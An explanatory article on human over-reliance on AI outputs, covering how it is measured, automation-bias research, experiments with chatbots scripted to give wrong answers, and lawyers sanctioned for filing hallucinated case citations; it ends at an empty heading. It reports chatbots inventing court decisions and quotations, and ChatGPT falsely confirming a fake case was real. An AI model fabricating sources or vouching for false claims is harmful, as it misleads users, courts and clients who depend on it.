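# Over-reliance on AI outputs, and how friction, confidence cues and sampled review affect checking

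## What over-reliance is and how it is measured

Over-reliance on artificial intelligence (AI) means accepting an AI system's output when that output is wrong. For example, a programmer who accepts a chatbot's code with a security hole in it has over-relied on the chatbot. Under-reliance means rejecting or redoing an output that was right. Appropriate reliance means accepting the right outputs and rejecting the wrong ones. Caution alone doesn't achieve this, because someone who rejects every output avoids over-reliance but gets no benefit from the system.

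Over-reliance describes what people do, not how they feel about the machine. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes it from trust. Trust makes people more likely to rely on a system, but so do deadlines and heavy workloads. A person can distrust a tool and still send off its answer because there is no time to write another.

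Over-reliance often stems from automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of research on AI risks, defines as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. This bias can lead to errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. A writer using a spell-checker may make the first kind of error by accepting a correction that inserts the wrong word, and the second by overlooking a misspelling that the software did not underline.

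### Four outcomes and a worked example

An output is right or wrong, and the user accepts or rejects it, so there are four possible outcomes. Suppose an AI system gives a user 100 answers, of which 90 are right. The user accepts 87 of the right ones and 8 of the wrong ones.

| | User accepts | User rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | 87 (appropriate reliance) | 3 (under-reliance) | 90 |
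| **AI is wrong** | 8 (over-reliance) | 2 (appropriate reliance) | 10 |
| **Total** | 95 | 5 | 100 |

The user's acceptance rate is 95%. The over-reliance rate is 80%, because it counts only the wrong answers and the user accepted 8 of those 10. The under-reliance rate is a little over 3%, because the user rejected 3 of the 90 right answers. A wrong answer that the user accepts and someone then uses or passes on is an escaped error.

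The acceptance rate alone does not reveal over-reliance or under-reliance. A second user could also accept 95 answers but reject five wrong ones, for an over-reliance rate of 50% and no under-reliance. A third could reject five right answers and accept every error, and would have the same 95% acceptance rate. A user who rejected five answers at random would accept 9.5 of the ten errors on average, so the user in the table is doing only slightly better than chance.

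Comparing the acceptance rate with the system's accuracy does not help either. A perfect checker would accept exactly 90 answers here, but so would one who rejected ten right answers and accepted all the wrong ones.

The arithmetic is short. Write $p$ for the share of outputs that are right, $u$ for the under-reliance rate and $o$ for the over-reliance rate. The acceptance rate is then

$$a = p(1-u) + (1-p)\,o$$

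which in the example is 0.87 + 0.08. Someone who knows both $a$ and $p$ still has one equation with two unknowns. The formula also has an awkward consequence for good systems. The over-reliance rate counts only in proportion to $1-p$, so with a system that is right 99% of the time, the whole difference between catching every error and catching none moves the acceptance rate by a single percentage point. The better the AI, the less anyone can learn about over-reliance by watching how often people click "accept".

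Measuring over-reliance directly requires knowing which outputs are wrong. In ordinary work, nobody knows this at the time, and errors may be so rare that collecting enough of them would take a long time. Experimenters therefore insert wrong answers and count how many people accept them, as in the tests that gave chatbot users answers known to be false.

*EduPanel* (2026) studied an AI system that rates videos of teaching. The researchers mixed planted errors with correct AI ratings and asked experts how far they agreed with each. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. The share of wrong outputs that a reviewer notices when looking at them is called the detection rate. It would mean little without the rate of wrong objections, since a reviewer who objects to everything detects every error. The experts also seldom acted on their doubts,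 revising their own ratings in 21% of instances where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right. An error can therefore get through either because the reviewer misses it or because the reviewer notices it but doesn't correct it.

Splitting the results by whether the AI was right can also change what an experiment seems to have found. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested AI advice that draws on several kinds of data. Adding written explanations raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, participants correctly overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. The combined score alone could therefore suggest that the explanations helped participants spot bad advice, when there was no measurable improvement.

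### What accept-or-reject scoring leaves out

The four-cell table ignores what the user thought before seeing the AI's answer. If a user already believed a wrong answer and the AI then gave the same one, the table records over-reliance, although the AI may have had no influence. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that 20 of them dealt with this by having participants answer first, then see the advice, then decide again. Researchers can then examine the cases where participants' first answers differed from the AI's. One measure counts how many participants switched from a wrong answer after receiving correct advice, and another counts how many kept a correct answer after receiving wrong advice.

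This measure is cleaner, but hardly anyone writes down their own answer before asking a chatbot, and having to do so may itself make people think harder about the advice. The review also found that 20 of the 22 experiments used novices, usually lay people or crowd workers, and that seven simulated the AI. Percentages from such studies are better for comparing designs than for predicting how often a hospital or a law firm will miss an error.

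Guo, Wu and colleagues raise a more basic objection in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024). In published experiments, the same people seem to rely on AI both too little and too much. A person working with an AI often does better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone. This suggests under-reliance, since the person would have scored higher by following the AI every time. Yet most of the mistakes are wrong AI answers that the person accepted, which is over-reliance by the usual definition.

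Guo and colleagues argue that the usual definition mixes up two faults. A person can follow the AI too often or too seldom overall, or follow it about the right number of times but on the wrong occasions. To separate the two, they define reliance as the probability of following the AI when its recommendation differs from the person's own, and compare real people with an ideal decision-maker who makes the best use of the same information. They then work out how well the ideal decision-maker would do if forced to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did. The drop in performance under that constraint is the loss from relying too much or too little. The remaining gap between the constrained ideal and the real person is the loss from poor discrimination, meaning failure to tell good advice from bad.

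This split can be roughly applied to the 100 answers. The user rejected only five, so even a perfect judge who rejected that many would have missed five of the ten errors. Five of the eight missed errors therefore come from accepting too much, and the other three from rejecting correct answers instead of incorrect ones. Guo and colleagues suggest different remedies for these two problems. People who misjudge how accurate the AI is may need to see its track record, while people who know its accuracy but cannot pick out the bad answers may need better information or a stronger reason to think.

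Their framework also allows for bad luck, since a sensible person with good evidence will sometimes accept a wrong answer, and it would be odd to call that a failure. It takes into account the time and effort needed to check an output as well. Raees and Papangelis note that people over-rely less when a correct answer matters to them, as with an email to their boss, than when it matters little, as with judging the mood of a tweet. Still, anyone can compute the simple rate from planted errors, and 13 of the 22 experiments in their review report it.

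All of these measures are hard to apply to chatbots. A long answer can be right in most sentences and wrong in one, and a user may accept the argument but reject the conclusion. Ibrahim and colleagues add that influence can build up over many turns of a conversation, with no single moment of acceptance to score. They propose tracking how much of the AI's text users keep in their final version, whether they open the sources, and whether they achieve their goals. These measures are closer to real use but harder to turn into a rate that can be compared across products.

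### Where the idea comes from

Researchers worried about people supervising machines long before chatbots existed. In the classic paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. She described how a company installs an automatic control system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job properly. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". If the computer takes more factors into account than a person can, and does so faster, the person can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable.

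Bainbridge also cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Having operators keep a written log did not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The paper warned against artificially raising the computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the system. It also mentioned a study in which computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions and had the extra work of checking the computer.

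In the 1990s the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier, with colleagues at NASA, studied over-reliance on automation in a flight simulator. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes a test in which 80 students tracked a target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six, so students could make errors of omission by missing them. It gave wrong instructions for another six, so students could make errors of commission by following them. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always correct.

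The students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for those without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, even though the evidence against those instructions was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

In the experiment that Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated as cause for alarm about modern cockpits, students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for those without it. But on the twelve events where the aid failed, students who had it got about 5.6 right, and those without it about 11.8. Whether the aid is worth having depends on what those events are, since missing an engine fire could outweigh a better average.

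The aid was 94% reliable in announcing events and in giving correct instructions, and the students guessed about 81% and 82%. They followed its mistakes even though they underestimated it, so blind faith does not explain the result very well. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues offered a different explanation in *Automation Bias*, after a study in which professional pilots flew scenarios that invited both kinds of error. They describe the machine's cues as a "heuristic replacement" for vigilant searching, meaning a mental shortcut that takes the place of looking. Alberdi et al. (2009), who studied computer alerts in health care, object to the term "over-reliance" because they think it hides the variety of causes and leads organisations towards favourite fixes, such as training, that address only some of them.

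Skitka's second experiment, with 144 students working alone or in pairs, gives that objection some support. Adding a second crew member, telling students that they must verify every instruction, and showing the word "Verify" with each instruction on the screen made no difference to either kind of error. Students whose training explained the two kinds of error followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, against 3.84 after ordinary training, but the training did not reduce omissions. This makes sense, because a trained person can become suspicious of a wrong instruction but has no such cue when the system is silent.

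*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, found automation bias in experts as well as novices, so the problem is not limited to students in a simulator. The review linked complacency, in which people monitor a machine less closely, to handling several tasks at once, when manual work competes with the automated task for attention. People in busy cockpits and most offices work under these conditions.

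Because telling people to check has so little effect, researchers and designers have tried changing the conditions under which people check. One approach is friction, a deliberate extra step, delay or effort required before someone uses an AI output, such as having to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. Another is to add confidence cues, such as numbers, hedges or highlights, that show how likely an output is to be right, so that people can focus their checking where errors are most likely. A third is sampled review, which requires people to check randomly chosen outputs. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies use random subsets to track defects in AI-produced research.

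## Chatbot users given wrong answers

The students in Skitka's study could check the automated aid against gauges on the same screen, but someone who asks a chatbot a question often has only their own judgment to check the answer. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested how people use that judgment when the chatbot is wrong. Across three experiments, 1,372 people made a total of 9,593 attempts at puzzles.

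Shaw and Nave used seven reworded puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which every question has a tempting wrong answer. In the test's best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs ten cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The ball costs five cents. Adding the two prices is enough to catch the mistake.

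### A chatbot that was secretly right or wrong

In the first experiment, 359 people worked on puzzles in a university laboratory. Of these, 121 worked alone, and the other 238 had a chatbot beside each puzzle, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they could question as much as they liked or ignore. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others, chosen at random, with a short explanation either way. Because the researchers scripted the mistakes, it matters little that stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o.

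| | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Puzzles solved** | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| **Trials on which people opened the chat** | – | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| **Followed its answer, after opening the chat** | – | 92.7% | 79.8% |

People who opened the chat and got a wrong answer followed it about four times out of five. Anyone who followed it got the puzzle wrong, so at most 20.2% of those who asked can have been right. The 31.5% accuracy in the table is higher because it also includes trials where people didn't open the chat. For the average to be 31.5%, those who didn't ask must have solved at least 44%, close to the 45.8% solved by the group with no chatbot. Nearly all of the drop in accuracy was therefore among people who asked, although they may also have been the ones who found the puzzles hardest.

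The 79.8% probably overstates the chatbot's influence. More than half of the answers from people working alone were also wrong, and many were presumably the same tempting answer that the faulty chatbot gave, so some participants would have had it in mind before they asked. Shaw and Nave count every such case as "cognitive surrender", their term for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, but they recorded what people typed, not how much thought went into it. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5%, about 14 percentage points, is a safer estimate of the wrong answers' effect.

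It was also reasonable for participants to ask the chatbot. It was right about half the time, so copying every answer would have scored about 50%, slightly better than the average person working alone. People with a chatbot averaged about 51% across both kinds of puzzle. In Guo and colleagues' terms, the loss came largely from poor discrimination, because participants followed wrong answers almost as readily as right ones.

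Having a chatbot also made people more confident. On a scale of 0 to 100, average confidence was 77.0 with it and 65.3 without it, and confidence did not fall significantly among people who were given more wrong answers. In the third experiment, participants rated their confidence after every puzzle, and the ratings were about the same whether the chatbot had been right or wrong. Confidence still had some predictive value, since the odds of a correct answer were about 22% higher for every ten points of confidence. But asking a product's reviewers how sure they are will reveal rather little about which outputs they should have rejected.

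### Deadlines, bonuses and feedback

In the second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave 228 of their 485 participants 30 seconds per puzzle and the rest as long as they wanted. The time limit lowered accuracy even without a chatbot. On the one puzzle that everyone had to do alone, accuracy was 32.6% with the limit and 46.9% without it.

The deadline didn't make people noticeably more likely to follow the chatbot's wrong answers, though. They followed 72.3% of them under the limit and 74.6% without it. Shaw and Nave pooled the three experiments and found that the deadline reduced the share of people who overruled a wrong answer and solved the puzzle by about 12 percentage points, to 6.2%. The share who overruled the chatbot and still got the puzzle wrong rose by about 8 points, to 13.8%. Running out of time counted as a wrong answer, which may explain some of this.

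A deadline also makes a good chatbot more useful. Under the 30-second limit, people who used it at least twice solved 71.3% of the puzzles it got right, about twice the rate of people working without it. Reviewers under time pressure therefore have good reason to rely on the AI when they are least able to correct it.

The third experiment tested whether money and feedback help people do better. Of 450 online participants, 238 earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned straight after each puzzle whether they had got it right. They overruled 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% among participants who got neither money nor feedback. They also followed more of its right answers, 92.2% against 87.6%, so they had not just become more suspicious. In the pooled data, the share who overruled a wrong answer and solved the puzzle rose by about 19 points,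 to 37.1%, but 57.9% still went along with the wrong answer.

The improvement is less impressive compared with how the same people did alone. Participants given the bonus and feedback solved 64.2% of puzzles without a chatbot and 45.5% when the chatbot was wrong, a gap of about 19 points. The other participants solved 42.4% and 30.7%, a gap of about 12 points. The results for working alone rest on one puzzle per person, so the difference between the gaps may not mean much, but there is no sign that motivation protected people from the harm of a wrong answer.

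The same people got the money and the feedback, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Participants who saw every answer marked could work out that the chatbot was unreliable, but real users, such as someone writing a report at work, usually get no such feedback. Money alone may have little effect, since bonuses made no difference in the emissions-data experiment described under "Extra steps before accepting an AI answer".

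### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) measured how often people declined to answer, which Shaw and Nave did not. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details that people seldom write about online, so that a chatbot would be likely to make up an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got almost all of the questions wrong. Participants could always leave a question blank or write that they didn't know.

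The table gives the share of questions on which they did so when nobody paid them for accuracy.

| Experiment | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| **1a:** live chatbot, on request | 36% | 6% |
| **1b:** pre-recorded wrong answers, on request | 44% | 3% |
| **2:** as 1b, plus confidence ratings | 17% | 1% |
| **3:** as 1b | 32% | 2% |
| **4:** AI answer shown automatically | 35% | 1% |

The drop from 44% to 3% is the largest of the five, but "I don't know" answers almost disappeared in all five, even when the AI's answer simply appeared on the screen, much as AI summaries now appear above search results. The starting figure in experiment 2 may have been low because asking people how confident they were encouraged them to guess.

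Accuracy also fell, from 27.5% without AI to 9.2% with it, across the experiments that tested accuracy without payment. Some people must have given up a right answer, or one they would have reached, for the AI's wrong one, because filling in blanks with bad guesses would not have reduced the number of right answers. Average confidence was 75.9 out of 100 with AI and 29.6 without it.

One objection is that these participants lost nothing by giving a wrong answer, so they might as well copy the one they had just read. Marcoccia and colleagues therefore paid some participants ten cents for each right answer, deducted ten cents for each wrong one, and paid nothing for "I don't know", so that guessing paid on average only if the guess was more likely right than wrong. In experiment 3, which reminded people of these rules at every question, the share of "I don't know" answers rose from 32% to 41%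 without AI and from 2% to 8% with it. Accuracy with AI rose from 11% to 16%.

These participants still answered 92% of the questions and got most of them wrong. Based on the published averages, they lost about six cents a question, while people without AI lost about half a cent.

These experiments don't show how accurate chatbot users are in general, because the AI was nearly always wrong by design. When the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, they were often right, though all three failed on the hardest one. The experiments did not test whether people are as likely to stop saying "I don't know" when the AI is usually right, and the researchers did not record whether anyone looked the answers up elsewhere. The result is still a concern for anyone who builds a review tool with an "unsure" button, because if reviewers stop feeling unsure once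 they have read the AI's answer, few unsure verdicts would be weak evidence that the outputs are fine.

### Why people accept wrong answers

One possible reason is fluent wording. Shaw and Nave suggest that people treat smooth, confident prose as a mark of authority, so they don't feel the doubt that would normally make them stop and think. Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that people given a ready-made answer more readily feel they know enough to reply. Both ideas fit the rise in confidence, but neither team varied the wording, so their results cannot show whether a clumsy or hesitant chatbot would have misled fewer people. Marcoccia and colleagues add that their data cannot rule out another explanation, trust in AI.

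In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot with either a warm or a neutral tone. The chatbot was right on three questions and wrong on three. One question asked which single man-eating animal has caused the most deaths. The right answer was a tigress from Champawat, and the chatbot's wrong answer was a mosquito. When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with the warm version more often than with the neutral one. This shows that style alone can change how often people accept a mistake, although warmth is not the same as fluency.

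People may also rely on the chatbot to save effort. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who scored higher on a questionnaire about enjoying effortful thinking opened the chat less often. But the time limit in their second experiment did not increase use. People opened the chat on 49.9% of trials with the limit and 53.9% without it, perhaps because typing a question also takes time. Shaw and Nave believe that saving effort is only part of the explanation.

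Effort makes better sense when set against what a person stands to gain. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that over-reliance is a choice, though often not a conscious one, in which people weigh the cost of engaging with a task against the benefit. They put the argument in words, but a simple formula captures much of it. Let $p$ be the user's estimate of the chance that the AI is right, $d$ the chance that checking turns a wrong answer into a right one, $B$ the value to the user of a right answer over a wrong one, and $c$ the checking cost, meaning the time and effort needed to find out whether the answer is right. Checking is worth it when

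$$(1-p)\,d\,B > c$$

If an AI is wrong a fifth of the time and a right answer earns one cent, even a perfect check is worth only a fifth of a cent, and few people would spend a minute on it. If a right answer earns 50 cents, the same check is worth ten cents.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account in five maze experiments with 731 people. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested one, correctly in 80% of cases in most experiments. Some participants saw only the suggestion. Others also saw the AI's route, either as a highlighted line on the maze or as a written list of moves such as "left, up, right". When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it would discover the mistake.

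People shown only the AI's suggested exit over-relied on it more in medium-sized mazes than in small ones. Highlighting the route made no measurable difference in small and medium mazes, but it reduced over-reliance in the largest (50 by 50 squares), where finding the way is laborious but tracing a line is fairly easy. Written directions were hard to follow and did no better than the suggested exit alone. In an extra test with 15 people, the highlighted line changed colour wherever it had crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong exit.

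A higher bonus also reduced over-reliance in the fourth experiment, in which 114 people solved some mazes for a bonus of one cent each and others for 50 cents. In the last experiment, people gave up more of their pay to work with highlighted routes than with written ones, so they did value easier checking. Vasconcelos and colleagues think many earlier studies found no benefit from explanations because reading the AI's explanation took as much effort as doing the task, which left people no reason to read it.

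However, the maze results overstate the value of explanations, because every wrong suggestion came with a route that visibly broke the rules. A chatbot's explanation of a wrong answer rarely has such an obvious flaw. Shaw and Nave's chatbot explained its wrong answers too, and people mostly followed those answers. The maze participants were also crowd workers playing a low-stakes game, which some of them enjoyed. The section on doctors given wrong AI advice covers whether expertise and higher stakes make people check more.

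The cost-benefit account can still explain why people don't check answers to puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem, where checking takes little effort, if they overestimate $p$. Someone who is sure that the chatbot is right sees almost no benefit in even a quick check, and a larger bonus doesn't help much because it multiplies a number close to zero. This could be why payment had so little effect on the film questions, where people were about 75% confident in answers that were mostly wrong. It could also be why Shaw and Nave had more success with a bonus and feedback together, since feedback shows people that $p$ is lower than they thought. The two tasks are too different for this to be more than a plausible explanation.

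By this formula, when an AI improves from 80% to 99% accuracy, the benefit of checking any one answer falls to a twentieth of what it was, so even a sensible user will check less. This is a problem for products that need human review. The reviewer's $B$ may also be far smaller than the employer's, because someone else bears most of the harm from a mistake. Making errors easier to see lowers $c$ and raises $d$ without having to persuade anyone to be more careful.

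### Checking outside the laboratory

Records of ordinary chatbot use are larger and more natural than experiments, but they seldom show which answers were wrong. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, based its *AI Fluency Index* (2026) on 9,830 conversations from one week that January. An automated system marked whether each conversation showed any of 11 behaviours, such as clarifying a goal or checking a fact.

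In 1,209 of the conversations, Claude produced what Anthropic calls an artifact, such as a document, a program or an interactive tool. Users in those conversations were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal and 14.5 points more likely to specify a format. But they were 3.7 points less likely to check facts, 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning, and 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context.

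Anthropic suggests that a finished look may lull people into accepting the content. Alternatively, people making an app or a page design may have fewer facts to check than people asking about law, or they may check elsewhere, by running the program or showing the draft to a colleague. Anthropic's data are correlational and cannot show which explanation is right. They cover a single week and users who were probably early adopters, and they miss any checking a user does by silently comparing an answer with their own knowledge. The index also does not record whether the outputs were right.

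The same caution applies to Anthropic's advice to keep a conversation going. Users who refined their requests over several turns were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning as those who didn't. Refining may make people more critical, but a longer exchange also gives them more chances to ask a critical question.

In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) looked at a much larger set of conversations, with 489,283 pairs of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message. In about three-quarters of the pairs, the user was replying to a claim or recommendation they could have checked. Of those replies, 28.7% asked for support or disputed the answer. An automated classifier made these judgments, and a reviewer agreed with it on about nine in ten of the replies it labelled as checking or challenging.

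Whether 28.7% is too low depends on how many of the answers were wrong, which the data do not show. The figure also leaves out every conversation that ended with the chatbot's answer, whether the user then used the answer or looked it up elsewhere. Checking may be hard because the chatbot rarely links to sources. Biswas and Lin found that nearly a third of the answers that users could have checked invoked research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address. Asking the chatbot "Are you sure?" is not an independent check, because the same system made the claim.

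Yazan and colleagues let participants consult any other source and used a browser extension to record whether they checked the chatbot's answers on other web pages. Reliance on the chatbot's wrong answers persisted. Whether participants checked depended mainly on the person, particularly how much they already trusted chatbots, rather than on the answer. Some checked every time, including some who wrongly assumed the questions were too hard for the chatbot, and others never checked.

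Participants who consulted another AI tended to be more accurate, but those who searched the web did not. Better links and easier searching will do little for people who never check, so a company that needs its AI outputs reviewed would have to make checking part of the job.

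## Lawyers who filed citations that do not exist

Checking is already part of a lawyer's job. In US federal courts, anyone who files a document certifies under Rule 11 of the civil procedure rules that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports their case. Lawyers show this support largely by citing earlier court decisions, usually with the volume and page where each appears so that others can look it up. Chatbots sometimes produce correctly formatted citations to decisions that no court made. Such invented material is called a hallucination.

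### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked a federal court to dismiss the case because Mata had missed the two-year limit for suing under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit.

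According to Judge Kevin Castel's opinion in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Schwartz had always practised in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases. He had heard about ChatGPT from the press and his family and assumed it was "like a super search engine". He first told it to argue that the bankruptcy had paused the deadline for suing, and it did so without citing any cases. He then asked it to "provide case law in support", to show him "specific holdings" and to "show me more cases". ChatGPT supplied them, and the lawyers later admitted that six of the decisions did not exist. Schwartz had seen only summaries and excerpts of the decisions.

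Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the document under penalty of perjury. LoDuca had read it for flow and grammar but looked up none of the cases. The lawyers then had several more chances to check them.

| Date in 2023 | Reason to check | What the lawyers did |
|---|---|---|
| **15 March** | Avianca's lawyers wrote that they could not find most of the cases, and listed seven | LoDuca passed the document on unread; Schwartz supposed the cases were unpublished or hard to get |
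| **11–12 April** | Castel ordered them to produce copies of the decisions | They got an extra week, then filed excerpts that ChatGPT had written |
| **4 May** | Castel ordered LoDuca to explain why he should not face sanctions | Schwartz admitted on 25 May that the cases came from ChatGPT |

Schwartz had searched for one of the decisions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and could not find it. It is unclear from his testimony whether he searched before the first filing or only before he submitted the excerpts. The *Varghese* excerpt named three real appeals judges, but it began with a claim over one man's death and turned into another man's complaint about being refused boarding. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish" and noted that LoDuca could have seen the problem from the opening passages. Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real. It replied that the case existed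 and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, two commercial legal databases.

Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 between them, and to write to Mata and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented decision. He had no objection to lawyers using reliable AI tools. He found that LoDuca acted in bad faith by signing without any inquiry, and that both men acted in bad faith after the warnings. He wrote that the record would look quite different if they had admitted the problem in March or April.

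### The record since 2023

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, has collected similar cases since April 2025 in a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It covers decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, plus some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The database held 87 cases in May 2025, when the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy wrote about it in *"AI Hallucination Cases," from Courts All Over the World* (2025). By 23 November 2026 it held 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

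Most of the filers are people representing themselves. The legal data company Vaquill analysed a copy of the database from 12 October 2026 and found 1,492 US cases, 885 involving self-represented people and 587 involving lawyers. In the UK, the barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate list. His *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) provisionally attributes 64% of 100 confirmed or suspected incidents to people representing themselves and 18% to lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear.

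Lawyers are the more informative group because they know how to look up a case and can lose their licences. Vaquill counted 4 US cases involving lawyers in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to mid-October. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, looked up the firms behind 114 of the earlier cases and found that 90% were solo practices or had no more than 25 lawyers. Such firms also make up most of the profession, so the 90% figure does not show that their lawyers are more careless.

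The largest sum in a US case involving a lawyer was $110,204, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. That figure may include the other side's legal fees as well as fines, and the median among the 158 cases with a recorded sum was $3,000. Some lawyers and clients have faced other consequences. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark case, a New York judge entered judgment against the client in February 2026 because the lawyer kept filing false citations. In October she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,878 in fees and costs, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026). In another case, a federal appeals court suspended lawyers from practising before it for six months. A federal prosecutor with thirty years' experience resigned in March 2026 over a brief containing fabricated quotations, according to the National Law Review's *Don't Let Your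 Lawyer's AI Problem Become Yours*.

Judges have made the same mistake. In July 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings after lawyers pointed out errors, and each later told Senator Chuck Grassley that someone in his office had used AI. According to the law firm Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026), the Mississippi order cited an appeals decision that did not exist, misquoted the state law and attributed statements to people who were not real. In October 2026 an appeals court threw out the injunction in that case and sent it to a different judge. An Oklahoma state judge has also admitted that one of his orders contained two citations invented by ChatGPT.

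### Why the lawyers did not look

Checking whether a cited case exists takes minutes. The New York lawyer Tricia Lindsay swore that she routinely checked her citations by hand, but Judge Gabriel Gorenstein found this obviously false for the two briefs in question, because a manual check "would have instantly shown" that each citation was fake or inaccurate. He fined her $2,500, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026).

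According to the cost-benefit account under "Chatbot users given wrong answers", a check should almost always be worth doing if it takes little effort and skipping it carries a personal penalty. A lawyer who doesn't check a citation must be nearly certain that it is right, expect nobody to notice if it is wrong, or not be weighing the effort against the risk at all. Judges' findings give some indication of which explanation applies, but they cover only lawyers who were caught, and a lawyer facing sanctions has a strong reason to plead ignorance.

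Schwartz's belief that ChatGPT was a search engine could explain his first filing, since a search engine may return the wrong case but doesn't invent one. It is a poor explanation for his later filings. Castel rejected Schwartz's claim that he could not imagine until May that the cases were invented, because by then Schwartz had read Avianca's objection and the judge's orders and had failed to find *Varghese* himself.

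In a Louisiana case from May 2026, a law clerk found quotations that Claude had fabricated in a lawyer's first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. The judge fined him $1,000, ordered him to take a course, and wrote that ignorance of the risks "is no longer an excuse", according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).

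Other lawyers trust a tool because of who sells it. Vaquill found 117 US lawyer cases in which the tool was named. About 57 involved ChatGPT, and roughly 30 to 40 involved products sold to lawyers. In a preregistered test cited in *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), commercial legal research tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. General-purpose models did so on at least 58%. Both results are for older systems.

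Delegation has stronger support in the findings. LoDuca had worked with Schwartz for more than 25 years and assumed his work was reliable. He did not ask how Schwartz had done the research, although he knew that Schwartz was unfamiliar with federal law. Schwartz was relying on ChatGPT, so two lawyers handled the document and neither checked it. Similarly, Skitka's simulator study found that adding a second crew member did not reduce errors.

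Lawyers also delegate the checking to AI. The lawyer in *Flycatcher* ran his brief through three rounds of AI review and never checked the citations personally. The judge found that 14 of the 60 cases the brief cited did not exist.

Deadlines contributed to some of these filings. In *In re Richburg*, a lawyer with forty years' experience asked Microsoft's Copilot for supporting cases while hurriedly drafting a motion over a weekend. The court's order recorded his remorse for "blind reliance" on a tool he did not seem to understand. Pfefferkorn describes overworked lawyers in small offices, for whom these tools seem to offer relief from this pressure. But Schwartz had obtained an extra month to write his first filing and an extra week to produce the cases. A rushed weekend can explain one unchecked brief, but it does not explain why the *Flycatcher* lawyer filed new false citations after the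 judge had questioned the first ones.

### Certificates, fines and automatic checkers

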